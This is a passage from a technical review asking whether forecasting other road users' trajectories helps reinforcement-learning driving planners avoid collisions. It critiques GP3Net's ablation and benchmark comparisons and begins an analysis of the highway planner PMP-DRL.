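# Whether predicting other road users' trajectories improves collision avoidance in reinforcement-learning driving planners

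## How a driving planner learns and what a trajectory predictor could add

A driving planner is the part of an autonomous vehicle's software that decides when the vehicle accelerates, brakes, steers or changes lane. *Trajectory-Prediction with Vision* (Singh, 2023) describes the usual software as a chain of four modules. Detection finds the objects around the vehicle, tracking links the detections over time, trajectory prediction estimates where each object will go next, and planning chooses a path. Engineers can write the planner's rules by hand or train it to imitate human drivers. They can also use reinforcement learning, in which the planner drives in a simulator, receives a numerical reward for what happens, and gradually changes its behaviour to increase that reward.

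A reinforcement-learning planner may not need a separate module to predict other road users' trajectories. Over many simulated crashes, it could learn which traffic patterns lead to collisions without computing where a particular car will be in three seconds. Several research groups have added a predictor anyway, expecting fewer collisions. Whether they should expect that depends on what the planner could already learn without one.

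### Learning from rewards

At each time step, the planner receives an observation, which describes the traffic, and returns an action. The learned function from observation to action is the policy, and the vehicle it controls is the ego vehicle. Each exchange with the simulator during training is a training step. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues, 2025) uses a compact version of this set-up. The observation contains the ego vehicle's state, the road within 50 m, and the relative positions, speeds and headings of other vehicles. The action is one of 91 combinations of acceleration and steering angle. The reward is +1 for reaching the destination and −0.75 each for a collision and for leaving the road.

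Rewards often arrive well after the actions that led to them. Braking now may prevent a collision three seconds later, so the learning algorithm scores an action by the sum of all the rewards that follow it, with later rewards reduced by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1: R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …. At ten steps per second, a collision 3 s away still counts for about 74% of its penalty if γ = 0.99, but only about 21% if γ = 0.95. The value of a situation is the expected discounted sum from there on, and the optimal value, V*, is the highest that any policy could achieve. A good value estimate is already a kind of forecast, since it has to reflect the chance of a crash ahead, but it summarizes the future in a single number.

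The planner's observation never contains everything that matters, such as other drivers' intentions or a cyclist behind a parked lorry. The standard model for this is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), which *Graph-based Prediction and Planning Policy Network (GP3Net) for scalable self-driving* (Chowdhury, Shivaraman and colleagues, 2023) uses for its planner. In a POMDP, as Sinha and Mahajan (2024) explain in *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs*, the world has a hidden state that the planner observes only partially at each step. In principle, the planner may base its action on the whole history of observations and past actions. Practical policies use less of this history. Some receive a short window of past frames, and the policy of Cornelisse and colleagues receives only the current frame.

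Two learning algorithms recur in the driving experiments. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced the first, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which adjusts the policy directly. PPO runs the current policy for a batch of steps and estimates each action's advantage, which is how much better the outcome was than the value estimate had predicted. It then makes several passes over the batch, making actions with a positive advantage more probable and the others less probable. A single batch could easily push the policy too far, so PPO compares each action's new probability with its old one and removes the incentive to move that ratio beyond 1 ± ε, with ε set to 0.2 in the main experiments. On seven simulated robotics tasks, scored so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1, PPO scored 0.82 with this clipping and −0.39 without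 it. *Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2024) counts PPO among the most popular algorithms that learn from fresh experience collected by their own policy.

Double deep Q-learning estimates the value of every available action and picks the action with the highest estimate. Ordinary deep Q-learning trains its network towards the reward just received plus γ times the highest value that the network assigns to any action in the next situation. The highest of several noisy estimates tends to be too high. Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, calculate that with ten equally good actions and errors spread evenly between −1 and 1, the maximum is about 0.82 too high on average. Their remedy uses one network to choose the next action and an older copy of it to evaluate that choice. *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) notes that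 this only partly removes the bias. The method needs a list of actions to compare, so it suits planners that choose between manoeuvres. For instance, Chowdhury, Veerendranath and colleagues (2023), in *Predictive Maneuver Planning with Deep Reinforcement Learning (PMP-DRL)*, give their planner five sideways options, from hard left to hard right, and four speed options.

### What a predictor computes

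A trajectory predictor takes each road user's recent positions and returns predicted positions for a number of future time steps, which together span the prediction horizon. Some predictors return a single path. Others return several, because the same past can lead to different futures. In Singh's example, a pedestrian who has stepped onto a crossing against a red signal may either walk on or turn back. Other predictors return an occupancy map, a top-down grid of the areas that vehicles will probably occupy. The simplest predictor is the constant-velocity predictor, which assumes that all road users keep their present speed and direction.

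That assumption can fail when another driver brakes. For example, an ego vehicle travelling at a steady 10 m/s is 30 m from the point where its path crosses another car's, so it will get there in 3 s. The other car is 24 m from the same point and travelling at 8 m/s. A constant-velocity predictor has it arriving in 24/8 = 3 s too, and so predicts a collision. But the other driver is braking at 2 m/s². If the braking continues, the car will stop after 8²/(2 × 2) = 16 m, 8 m short of the crossing point, and the ego vehicle can drive on.

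Like the constant-velocity predictor, a policy that receives positions and speeds from one frame cannot tell a braking car from a cruising one. If both are 24 m from the crossing and moving at 8 m/s, the policy has to respond to them in the same way, and training can only find the best compromise. Earlier positions make it possible to calculate the missing acceleration. The braking car was 33 m from the crossing one second ago and 28.25 m from it half a second ago. It covered 4.75 m in the first half-second and 4.25 m in the next, a deceleration of 2 m/s². A history-based predictor can recover this from positions alone if the history is long enough. With three frames only 0.1 s apart, the two distances would differ by 2 cm, and small errors in the measured positions would hide the difference.

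Here the constant-velocity forecast produces a false alarm, but it can also miss a real collision. A car 33 m away at 8 m/s that is accelerating at 2 m/s² reaches the crossing after 3 s, together with the ego vehicle, while the constant-velocity forecast has it arriving about a second later. The car's past motion also doesn't fully determine what it will do next. The braking driver may release the brake after one second, continue at 6 m/s and cross about 0.8 s behind the ego vehicle. A predictor needs data on other drivers at other crossings to estimate how likely that is.

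Researchers usually score predictors by displacement error, the distance between a predicted position and the true one. Average displacement error is the mean over all time steps in the horizon, and final displacement error uses only the last step. For the braking car, the constant-velocity forecast is wrong by 1 m after one second, 4 m after two and 9 m after three, so the average error over those steps is 4.7 m and the final error is 9 m. *Measuring What Matters* (2025) writes the general measure as a mean over all predicted paths and time steps, and treats the common alternatives as variants of it. When a predictor offers several paths, the "minimum" versions count only the best one. *Planning-inspired Hierarchical Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving* (2023) uses these together with a miss rate, the share of scenarios in which none of six predicted paths ends within 2 m of the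 truth. These scores are generous for judging a predictor's use to a planner, because they require only one good path among the six, and the planner cannot identify that path in advance.

A low displacement error also does not guarantee good driving. In *What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?*, Tran, Wu and colleagues (2023) ran eight predictors with two conventional planners (neither used reinforcement learning) in a simulator where other road users react. Average displacement error on a fixed dataset did not correlate significantly with driving performance, a combined score for safety, comfort and efficiency. Error measured while the planner was driving correlated much better. Their explanation is that a different predictor changes how the ego vehicle moves, the surrounding traffic responds, and the predictor then faces situations that are not in the dataset.

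### Three rates that do not convert into each other

The driving results come as collision rates, near-collision rates and success rates, and the same name can cover quite different counts.

Collision rates are reported in different units. Cornelisse and colleagues calculate the percentage of vehicles that hit something in each scenario, then average over scenarios. One collision therefore counts as 50% in a scenario with two vehicles and 10% in a scenario with ten, so they also report the percentage across all vehicles pooled together. Rates per episode also depend on the distance driven. A policy that crashes in one episode out of 200 has a crash every 18 km if an episode covers 90 m, and every 200 km if it covers a kilometre. For comparison, Cornelisse and colleagues cite human rates of one police-reported crash per 800,000 km in the United States and one crash per 24,800 km in San Francisco,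 where the streets are harder to drive.

Near-collision rates depend on the threshold the experimenter chooses. In PMP-DRL, Chowdhury and colleagues project the ego vehicle's position 0.1 s ahead and count a near-collision if another vehicle is then inside a fixed zone extending about 4.9 m ahead and behind. The human drivers in their recorded motorway traffic have near-collision rates of 2.1% to 16.1%, depending on the road and the type of case, so dense traffic alone can evidently produce a high figure. Tran and colleagues call their measure a collision rate, but it counts the time steps in which the gap to another road user falls below 1 m, a threshold they chose because one of their planners hardly ever had a real collision.

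Success rates reflect both safety and whether the vehicle reaches its destination. For GP3Net, success means arriving without any collision. A planner can also fail by standing still, so a higher success rate may come from fewer crashes or from standing still less often. Cornelisse and colleagues count arrivals and collisions separately and let a vehicle drive on after a crash. In their test scenarios, 99.81% of vehicles reach the goal and 0.44% collide. These figures add up to more than 100%, so some vehicles did both.

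### Why the forecast may contain nothing new

Let h be everything that the policy receives about the past, and let f be the predictor. If f uses nothing beyond h, then the forecast f(h) is a calculation on data that the policy already has. Suppose that some policy drives well with h and f(h) together. A policy with h alone could match it, by computing f(h) as its first step and then choosing the same action. Conversely, a policy that receives f(h) can always ignore it. The best achievable value is therefore the same with and without the forecast:

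V*(h) = V*(h, f(h))

A predictor that draws one of several possible futures at random also cannot improve on the best policy of a planner that remembers its full history. Sinha and Mahajan show that the best deterministic policy for such a planner does as well as the best randomised one, so the random draw adds no benefit. An oracle predictor can improve on that policy because it takes the true future from the simulator, which is information that no history contains. Liu, Chang and colleagues (2022) use an oracle in *Intention Aware Robot Crowd Navigation with Attention-Based Interaction Graph* as an upper bound for their other predictors.

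If an ordinary predictor nevertheless reduces collisions, the gain must have another source, possibly faster learning. V* describes what a perfect learner would eventually reach, but real training stops after a fixed number of steps, sometimes well before convergence, the stage at which further training no longer changes performance noticeably. With a ready-made forecast, the policy could need many fewer training steps. A comparison of planners with and without a predictor could therefore depend on when performance is measured. Schulman and colleagues found such a dependence when they compared PPO with two other algorithms on 49 Atari games. By average reward over the whole of training, PPO won 30 games and its closest rival, ACER, won 18. By reward over the last 100 episodes, ACER won 28 and PPO won 19.

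A predictor could also help because the planner's network may be too small to represent the best policy. Driving networks can be small. For example, the one that Cornelisse and colleagues train has about 50,000 adjustable parameters. A separate predictor adds more parameters, so to rule out this explanation, an experimenter would have to give a larger network to the planner that has no predictor.

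The predictor may also carry knowledge from other data. Recorded traffic shows what each vehicle did next, so a predictor can learn from every vehicle at every moment, whereas a reward like the one above comes only with a crash, a road departure or an arrival. A predictor trained on recordings gives the policy a summary of how people drive, which the policy would otherwise have to learn from many crashes. The forecast is still a function of h, so it doesn't change V*, but it may help training get much closer to V*.

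V* itself can rise if the predictor has a history that the policy lacks. In the braking car example, the policy receives one frame and the predictor receives several, and the forecast cannot be computed from the single frame. According to Sinha and Mahajan, a shortened input loses nothing if it is enough to work out both the expected reward of each action and the probabilities of its own next value. Position and speed are not enough at the crossing, because the car's next speed depends on an acceleration that the frame does not show. A fixed window of past frames can also be insufficient, for example when a cyclist disappeared behind the lorry before the window began. Giving the policy the past frames would supply the same data as the predictor receives, so an experiment that adds a predictor to a single-frame policy should also test that policy with past frames and no predictor, to separate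 the effect of forecasting from the effect of the history.

Finally, the designer may use the forecast to change the reward. If the new reward penalises the policy for entering another road user's predicted path, the policy maximises a different sum, and the old V* no longer describes its goal. Collisions may fall because the new reward favours caution. A larger penalty for actual collisions might have had a similar effect without a predictor.

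Added inputs can also slow learning down. Every extra map or list of numbers brings new weights that start out random, and training has to establish by trial and error whether the input is useful. Van Hasselt and colleagues provide indirect evidence for this. They fitted curves to the true values of actions at a few sampled states. An inflexible curve missed some of the samples, while a more flexible one passed through all of them but was less accurate between them, which increased the overestimation. A policy network with more inputs similarly has more ways to fit its limited early experience by chance. The forecasts may also be poor early in training, because an ego vehicle that still drives erratically creates situations unlike those in the predictor's training data. Such a delay would fit GP3Net's training curves, where the version without a predictor did better on some measures for the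 first 2 million steps.

### Routes into the planner

The equality bears most directly on a forecast that serves as one more input, and designers have other options. *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025) argues that the form in which predictions reach the planner, and the handling of their uncertainty, matter alongside their accuracy. In reinforcement-learning planners there are five main routes:

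- As an extra input, the predicted positions or occupancy maps go into the policy beside the ordinary observation, as in GP3Net.
- As a penalty in the reward, the forecast costs the policy points during training whenever it moves into space that someone else will probably need, which is how Liu and colleagues train a robot to cross a crowd.
- As a check on actions, the forecast serves to test each option before the vehicle carries it out, as in *Goal-conditioned Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Sample-efficient and Safe Autonomous Driving at Intersections* (2025), which looks one second ahead and all but rules out any short-term target that leads to a predicted collision.
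- As simulated traffic to train in, a learned model of how the scene will develop generates practice material, such as the simulated drives on which *CorrectionPlanner* (2026) trains its collision detector.
- When the forecast is learned internally, there is no separate predictor, and the planner's own memory comes to hold whatever it needs to anticipate the next observation.

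## GP3Net: predicted occupancy maps as input to a CARLA driving policy

GP3Net gives its policy predicted occupancy maps as an extra input. The forecasts don't change the reward or block any action, so they can reduce collisions only if the policy learns to use them. Chowdhury and colleagues trained GP3Net with and without the predictor in the CARLA driving simulator, a fairly direct test of whether forecasts help. But they reported the outcome as learning curves, and every GP3Net score in their benchmark tables comes from the version with the predictor.

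### CARLA and its scripted traffic

CARLA simulates streets, weather, vehicles and pedestrians, while a separate program drives the ego vehicle by sending steering, throttle and brake commands. The other road users follow scripts. In the original version, described in *CARLA* (Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues, 2017), a basic controller keeps each vehicle in its lane, obeys traffic lights and speed limits, and decides what to do at junctions. Vehicles and pedestrians detect each other and try to avoid contact. Pedestrians prefer pavements and marked crossings but can cross the road anywhere. According to *Realistic pedestrian behaviour in the CARLA simulator using VR and mocap* (2023), experimenters can also use a module called the Traffic Manager to make vehicles ignore red lights or pedestrians, or to force them to change lane.

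These road users react to the ego vehicle, so CARLA offers a closed-loop test, unlike log replay. But scripted drivers are more regular than human drivers. *Learning End-to-end Autonomous Driving using Guided Auxiliary Supervision* (2018) calls CARLA's vehicles highly unrealistic because they behave deterministically, and reports adding noise to keep its policy from overfitting to the script. A predictor can learn such a script from recordings, but a policy can also learn it over millions of training steps in the same traffic. It is therefore hard to say whether a predictor would look more or less useful in CARLA than it would be among human drivers.

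Training in CARLA is slow. Dosovitskiy and colleagues stopped training their reinforcement-learning planner after 10 million steps, about 12 days of driving at ten steps per second. They considered this limited because other researchers commonly trained for hundreds of millions of steps. Chowdhury and colleagues compare their two versions at around 2 million and 5 million steps, or about 2.3 and 5.8 days of driving at the same rate.

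### From past positions to future maps

The predictor is a version of the Trajectron, which Ivanovic and Pavone published in 2019. Chowdhury and colleagues trained it before the policy, on recordings of CARLA traffic. To collect them, they let CARLA's own autopilot, the roaming agent, drive from place to place and record the positions of the vehicles around it every 0.4 s. The forecast then takes four steps:

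1. The predictor receives each vehicle's last eight positions, 0.4 s apart, along with its speeds and accelerations. Chowdhury and colleagues count this as 3.2 s of history, although the oldest position is 2.9 s old.
2. It treats the vehicles as points in a graph and links those within 45 m of each other. One recurrent network, which reads a sequence step by step, summarises each vehicle's own motion, and another summarises the motion of its neighbours.
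3. From these summaries it calculates a probability distribution over future velocities, made up of 16 overlapping bell curves. Adding velocity × time to the current position gives the next position, and repeating this gives seven positions, from 0.4 s to 2.8 s ahead.
4. GP3Net keeps only the most probable path of each vehicle and draws it onto top-down maps, one for each future time step.

On the map, each vehicle is a round patch that fades towards the edge:

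g(x, y) = exp(−((x − x₀)² + (y − y₀)²) / (2σ²))

Here (x₀, y₀) is the predicted position in pixels and σ sets the width of the patch. Both versions of the paper omit the minus sign, evidently a misprint, because without it the patch would get stronger with distance from the vehicle. With the minus sign, the value is 1 at the predicted position, 0.61 at a distance of σ and 0.14 at 2σ.

The fading is meant to represent uncertainty about the forecast, but it is crude because the patch is equally wide in all directions, whereas the position of a driver who may or may not brake is uncertain mainly along the lane. Chowdhury and colleagues don't give a value for σ or say whether it grows with the prediction horizon or is related to the spread that the predictor calculates in the third step. The map also includes only the most probable path. If a car has a 60% chance of going straight and a 40% chance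 of turning across the ego vehicle's path, the map shows it only going straight.

The quality of the forecasts is unknown, because Chowdhury and colleagues don't report the mean squared error they measured during training and didn't try a constant-velocity predictor in the predictor's place. It is also unclear where the training recordings came from, because the main text mentions different towns and the supplement only Town 1. *End-to-End Urban Driving by Imitating a Reinforcement Learning Coach* (Zhang, Liniger and colleagues, 2021) describes Town 1 as having only one-lane roads and T-junctions, so a predictor trained only there would not have been trained on roundabouts or motorway lane changes. Yet Chowdhury and colleagues credit the predictor with GP3Net's results across all kinds of town, and they highlight large improvements in the two towns with motorways.

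### What the policy receives and what earns a reward

The policy receives the predicted occupancy maps along with three other kinds of input. Maps of the present show the road layout, the planned route and the lane boundaries. Maps of the recent past show vehicles, pedestrians, traffic lights and stop signs. Measurements give the ego vehicle's throttle, brake, steering and velocity. An image-processing network compresses the 21 map layers, a smaller network processes the measurements, and together they produce 256 numbers. The policy uses these numbers to calculate one probability distribution for acceleration and one for steering, and draws its action from them. PPO trains all of these networks together, but not the predictor.

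The predictor makes its forecast from past motion that the policy also receives, at least in part. If the policy received all of it, the forecast could not raise the best achievable performance. Eight past maps each for vehicles, pedestrians and traffic signals would fill 24 layers, but the network accepts only 21 in total, so the policy probably receives a shorter history than the predictor unless several kinds of object share a layer. Any benefit from the forecast could then come partly from the older positions. A version with a longer history and no predictor would have tested this. The predictor uses only motion, without traffic lights or lane boundaries, so it may forecast that a car will drive through a red light that appears on the policy's own maps.

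The reward is a sum of terms, none of which uses the forecast:

- **Speed:** 1 − |v − v_assigned| / v_max, where v is the ego vehicle's speed, v_assigned is a speed that the simulator sets and v_max is the maximum allowed.
- **Position:** −0.5 times the distance from the centre of the route.
- **Heading:** minus the angle between the vehicle's heading and the route's.
- **Steering:** −0.1 if the steering has changed by more than 0.01 since the last step.
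- **Leaving the route:** −1 at 3.5 m or more from it.
- **Standing still:** −1 at 0.1 m/s or less.
- **End of the episode:** k₁ + k₂v, with both constants negative, so that ending an episode at high speed costs more. This term appears only in the version that Chowdhury and colleagues published at the AAAI conference in 2024.

An episode ends when the ego vehicle hits something, leaves its route, gets stuck, or runs a red light or stop sign. Even without the last term, the policy then loses any reward it could have earned in later steps. A vehicle that keeps to the assigned speed in the middle of its route earns about 1 point per step, and with the discount factor of 0.99, an endless series of such steps would be worth 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100 points.

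The speed assigned to GP3Net in its reward may also limit how much a predictor can contribute. Roach, the planner that Zhang and colleagues trained, has no predictor but otherwise closely resembles GP3Net. It learns with PPO in the same six towns, from similar maps, and most of its reward terms are the same. In Roach's reward, the desired speed falls towards zero as the vehicle approaches an obstacle that CARLA's rule-based hazard detector has found. Chowdhury and colleagues write only that the simulator assigns GP3Net's speed. If it does so in the same way, the reward already teaches GP3Net to slow down for vehicles ahead.

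### With and without the predictor

The supplement covers three measures. Two are collisions with the "layout", meaning fixed obstacles on the map, and the percentage of cases in which the ego vehicle leaves its lane. On both, Chowdhury and colleagues report that the version without a predictor did better up to 2 million training steps and that the version with one did well after that. They also report that the predictor improved the third measure, an overall driving score that includes penalties for infractions, after 2 million steps.

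The main text covers total reward and collisions with other vehicles. After 5 million training steps, the versions with and without the predictor had both learned to stay on the route and stop at red lights, but not yet to avoid other vehicles. The version with the predictor got better at avoiding them with further training.

The early deficit therefore concerns fixed objects and lanes. Chowdhury and colleagues report no early deficit in collisions with other vehicles, and they do not say at what step the predictor began to reduce them. GP3Net is not evidence that prediction causes more collisions with road users during the first 2 million steps.

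A crossover on these two measures is odd because a forecast of where cars will go contains no information about walls or lane markings. The forecast could help indirectly, for instance if the ego vehicle brakes earlier and no longer has to swerve out of its lane. But the two versions may also have differed by chance, since training starts from random network weights and random traffic, and training the same planner twice will not produce the same curve.

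Such differences can be large. Zhang and colleagues trained each variant of their planner with three random seeds, which fix the random choices in a run, and plotted the average and the spread. In a variant without one of their additions to PPO, one run collapsed while others trained successfully. For GP3Net's two versions, neither the text nor the captions mention repeated training runs or a spread. Chowdhury and colleagues mention five seeds, but for the benchmark tests of the version with the predictor. If each curve comes from one run, a difference caused by an unlucky seed could look just like the effect of the predictor.

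The two versions may also have differed in more than the predictor. The AAAI paper modifies PPO to pull the policy towards a preset distribution of actions, to make its exploration safer. Chowdhury and colleagues describe the version without a predictor only as PPO trained without the prediction module, so it is unclear whether it had this change. The change could matter a good deal, because Zhang and colleagues found that ordinary PPO got stuck standing still, and that a similar change to its exploration was enough to get it driving.

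Chowdhury and colleagues also give no benchmark score for the version without a predictor, and the text contains no collision rate for either version at any point in training. Neither version had learned to avoid other vehicles by 5 million steps, so the comparison only shows them partway through learning. Prediction may have sped up that learning, but it is unknown whether the version without it would have caught up by convergence.

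### Why the version with the predictor might start more slowly

Chowdhury and colleagues neither explain the early deficit nor test any explanation for it. If it is real, there are several candidates.

The future maps give the policy more inputs to learn from but add few weights. The first layer of the image network applies eight filters of 5 × 5 pixels to every map, so each future map adds 200 weights and seven add 1,400, while Roach's very similar network has about 1.5 million. The content of the maps is more likely to interfere with learning than the number of extra weights. While the new weights are still random, every patch that moves across a future map disturbs the later layers, including those that are learning to steer.

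Lane-keeping probably also dominates early training. The reward terms for position and heading apply at every step, and the episode ends if the ego vehicle strays 3.5 m from its route. Until the policy can stay on the road, forecasts of other cars are of little use. This would explain why the predictor brought no early benefit, but it would not explain worse early performance unless the extra inputs also did some harm.

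Early episodes are also likely to be short, because a new policy may crash or leave its route within a few seconds. Many episodes would then end before the 2.8 s forecast period is over, giving the policy few chances to learn what the patches mean. The predictor may also lack a full history at the start of each episode, depending on how GP3Net handles missing positions, which the paper doesn't explain.

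Fairly simple experiments could distinguish between these explanations. One version of the planner could receive blank future maps, and another could receive forecasts taken from unrelated moments. If only the unrelated forecasts slowed learning, the cause would be the forecasts' content rather than the size of the network. A third version could receive real forecasts only after it had learned to stay in its lane. Each version would need to be trained with several random seeds, or chance could explain the differences.

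### What the benchmark scores add

One of the benchmark tables, headed "Ablation Study", reports results only for the complete GP3Net. It covers Towns 1 and 2 on NoCrash, a CARLA benchmark, in the weather used for training and in new weather. The rate of crashes with vehicles ranges from 0.018 in Town 1 in training weather to 0.167 in Town 2 in new weather. This difference comes from the town and the test conditions, so it doesn't measure the predictor's effect.

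The other tables compare GP3Net mostly with planners that learned by imitation. The main one is DiGNet, which Cai, Wang and colleagues (2020) trained to copy an expert driver from 7.6 hours of driving in CARLA. GP3Net has higher success rates in all four towns where the two can be compared, but the table understates DiGNet's results in two of them. For Towns 4 and 5, Chowdhury and colleagues print 67.5% and 69.8%, which are the scores of a weaker DiGNet variant. Cai and colleagues report 72.8% and 75.0% for the full system. They also tested a simpler variant, GAT, which beat the full system in Town 5.

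| Success rate (%) | Town 3 | Town 4 | Town 5 | Town 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiGNet, as printed in the GP3Net paper | 80.2 | 67.5 | 69.8 | 78.2 |
| DiGNet, original results | 80.2 | 72.8 | 75.0 | 78.2 |
| GAT, original results | 76.0 | 71.0 | 81.5 | 78.2 |
| GP3Net | 82.5 | 75.0 | 82.8 | 82.5 |

With the original figures, GP3Net's average lead over DiGNet shrinks from 6.8 to 4.2 percentage points. Its lead over the better of the two rivals in each town averages 2.5 points. GP3Net was trained in all four towns, but DiGNet was not trained in Town 4. Cai and colleagues also repeated any episode in which the ego vehicle got stuck in a traffic jam. Their driving score penalises only collisions, while GP3Net's also penalises traffic violations, so the driving scores are not comparable.

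The comparison across weather conditions has a similar problem. GP3Net succeeds in 88% to 98% of episodes, and the imitation learner HIIL in 80% to 89%. But HIIL has to interpret images from a front camera, while GP3Net receives maps from the simulator, which don't show rain. Even a much larger lead over either rival would not show what the predictor contributes, because the planners also differ in learning method, training data and inputs.

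Roach is a better comparison, although Chowdhury and colleagues don't include it. Zhang and colleagues tested Roach and a variant without their exploration term on the dense-traffic version of NoCrash. Chowdhury and colleagues probably tested GP3Net under similar conditions, since they mention twice as many pedestrians as in their other benchmark, which roughly matches the dense version.

| Success rate on NoCrash (%) | Town 1, training weather | Town 1, new weather | Town 2, training weather | Town 2, new weather |
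|---|---|---|---|---|
| GP3Net (predictor) | 96 | 98 | 94 | 80 |
| Roach (no predictor) | 91 ± 4 | 90 ± 7 | 83 ± 3 | 83 ± 3 |
| Roach without exploration term (no predictor) | 95 ± 3 | 95 ± 3 | 83 ± 5 | 87 ± 6 |

GP3Net's success rate averages 92%, compared with 87% for Roach and 90% for the Roach variant. GP3Net is clearly ahead in Town 2 in training weather but behind there in new weather. Its own success rate differs by 14 points between the two conditions, although the weather doesn't change the maps it receives, so something else must have caused the difference, possibly the random traffic. That difference is larger than any of GP3Net's leads over Roach. Zhang and colleagues also picked the best saved copy of each planner from all their training runs, which favours Roach. These results give little reason to think that the predictor raised the success rate much, but they can't rule it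 out because the two planners come from different laboratories.

Success rates combine several kinds of failure, so the crash rates might be a better measure of whether prediction helps avoid collisions. Chowdhury and colleagues don't state the unit for these rates, but it can't be crashes per episode. In Town 4, GP3Net reached its destination in 93.75% of episodes but did so without a collision in only 75%, so at least 18.75% of episodes included a crash. Crash rates per episode would therefore total at least 0.1875, but the three rates for that town add up to only 0.11. Crashes per kilometre would fit, because the benchmark routes in Town 4 average 2.4 km, according to Zhang and colleagues. That would make 0.27 crashes per route, close to the 25% of episodes that failed.

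On that reading, GP3Net can be compared with Roach in Towns 1, 3, 4 and 6, where Zhang and colleagues measured 0.12 collisions with vehicles and 0.04 with pedestrians per kilometre for Roach. Weighting GP3Net's results by the number of routes Zhang and colleagues used in each town gives about 0.04 with vehicles and 0.11 with pedestrians, so GP3Net would hit vehicles less often than Roach but pedestrians more often. We would expect this pattern if the forecasts were useful, because the future maps, as Chowdhury and colleagues describe them, show only vehicles. They trained a second predictor for pedestrians but don't mention drawing its output on the maps. The evidence is weak, though, because most of the pedestrian collisions come from Town 3, and because the number of vehicles and pedestrians strongly affects both rates but the traffic density in GP3Net's tests is unknown.

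### Follow-up work

*Deep Attention Driven Reinforcement Learning (DAD-RL) for Autonomous Decision-Making in Dynamic Environment* (Chowdhury, Shivaraman and colleagues, 2024) presents the group's next planner, which has no trajectory predictor. The policy instead uses about two seconds of each vehicle's past motion. An attention mechanism learns how much weight to give each surrounding vehicle and combines these histories into one summary. The group tested the planner in SMARTS, another driving simulator, with 50 episodes for each of five scenarios.

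Neither DAD-RL nor its strongest rival, the Scene-Rep Transformer, has a separate predictor, but the Scene-Rep Transformer is trained to make its internal summary of the scene predictive of what comes next. DAD-RL collided in none of the episodes with a left turn across traffic, compared with 4% for the Scene-Rep Transformer, whose rates come from its own publication. On three increasingly long roundabout routes, DAD-RL collided in 4%, 12% and 20% of episodes, compared with 12%, 18% and 24% for the Scene-Rep Transformer. DAD-RL did much worse in the double merge, where the ego vehicle has to change lanes between streams of traffic, with seven collisions (14%) against one (2%).

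Chowdhury and colleagues suggest that a prediction module could solve the problem with the double merge, which depends on judging when a gap in moving traffic will open. This is plausible, and the double merge would be a good test of whether forecasts help, but they did not add such a module to DAD-RL, so the idea remains untested.

*Predictive Motion Planning for Safe and Efficient Autonomous Driving* (Chowdhury, 2024), the doctoral thesis of GP3Net's first author, covers GP3Net, DAD-RL and the group's earlier highway planner. In the abstract, Chowdhury concludes that the findings show the importance of predictive motion planning. The results cited there are comparisons with other models, not a new test of GP3Net with and without its predictor. No other research group appears to have repeated that test.

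## Highway lane-change planners with predicted positions as input

The group behind GP3Net had already built the motorway planner PMP-DRL, which also takes predicted positions as input. The ablation for PMP-DRL changes the learning method along with the forecast, so it can't support Chowdhury and colleagues' conclusion that prediction makes the planner's driving safer and more comfortable. Two lane-change studies from 2025 and 2026 keep the learning method fixed and find far fewer collisions with a forecast. In both, however, the forecast also supplies information that the policy otherwise lacks.

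### From recorded traffic to occupancy grids

PMP-DRL drives in traffic replayed from the NGSIM recordings, which give the position of every vehicle ten times a second on stretches of two Californian motorways, I-80 and US-101. The recordings cover 45 minutes on each motorway, divided into three parts by congestion. Chowdhury and colleagues trained the planner on the light and heavy traffic and tested it on the medium traffic. In each episode, the planner takes over one recorded car, and all the others repeat their recorded paths.

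The predictor comes from *Spatio-Temporal Look-Ahead Trajectory Prediction using Memory Neural Network* (Rao and Sundaram, 2021). It is a small recurrent network with six hidden neurons, each paired with a memory neuron that keeps a running average of its past outputs. The network takes a vehicle's latest displacement and predicts the next one. Feeding each output back in as the next input 30 times gives a 3 s forecast. The network handles each vehicle separately, so it can't anticipate that a car will brake because the one in front has braked. On US-101, its root-mean-square error after 3 s was 1.38 m, compared with 3.13 m for a constant-velocity predictor.

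PMP-DRL then enters the forecasts in a grid of three lanes by 13 cells, which reaches about 27 m ahead of the ego vehicle and 27 m behind it. The cell where the predictor places a vehicle gets the probability

P(t) = 0.47 + √(0.236 − 0.004t)

where t is the time ahead in tenths of a second. This falls from 0.96 at the start to 0.81 after 3 s, and the eight neighbouring cells share the remainder equally. The formula is the same for a car that is cruising steadily and one that is braking hard. The cells are also more than 4 m long, so errors of 1.4 m and 3.1 m will often put a car in the same cell. Much of the learned predictor's advantage over constant velocity could disappear on this grid, but Chowdhury and colleagues didn't try the simpler predictor.

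The policy receives 60 of these maps, roughly half showing the last 3 s and half the next 3 s. The predictor also uses 3 s of history, but its input is exact positions, while the past maps show only which cell a car was in. A car driving 1 m/s faster than the ego vehicle can stay in one cell for 4 s. The predicted maps may therefore give the policy information about small speed differences that the past maps don't show.

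The 3 s prediction horizon comes from the group's earlier imitation learner. In *An efficient Deep Spatio-Temporal Context Aware decision Network (DST-CAN)*, Chowdhury, Sundaram and colleagues (2022) tested that learner with horizons of 1, 3 and 5 s, measuring how often its decisions matched a set of written traffic rules. The 3 s horizon scored best, but by no more than half a percentage point on any measure, and the test involved no driving.

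Chowdhury and colleagues trained PMP-DRL in two stages. They first trained an image-processing network on the maps to imitate the written rules. They then froze that network and used double deep Q-learning to train only the layers that turn its output into a decision, so reinforcement learning never changed how the planner processes the forecasts. The reward depends on the distance to other vehicles, closeness to the human driver's path, and staying on the road. It includes no penalty for predicted collisions.

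### An ablation that changes the learning method

Chowdhury and colleagues compare three planners to show the value of prediction. The first receives only the present map, the second receives the past and present maps, and the third receives the past, present and predicted maps. But the first two learned by imitation, while the third, PMP-DRL, learned by reinforcement. Any difference between the second and the third could therefore come from the prediction, the learning method or both.

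A better comparison is with an imitation learner, reported in another of their tables, that does receive the forecast. If Chowdhury and colleagues trained it and the second planner in the same way, the two differ only in that the imitation learner has the predicted maps. The table below combines their results. "Agree" covers situations where the human driver followed the written rules, and "conflict" covers the rest. Under the rules, a driver with too little space ahead should change lanes if there is room and brake otherwise.

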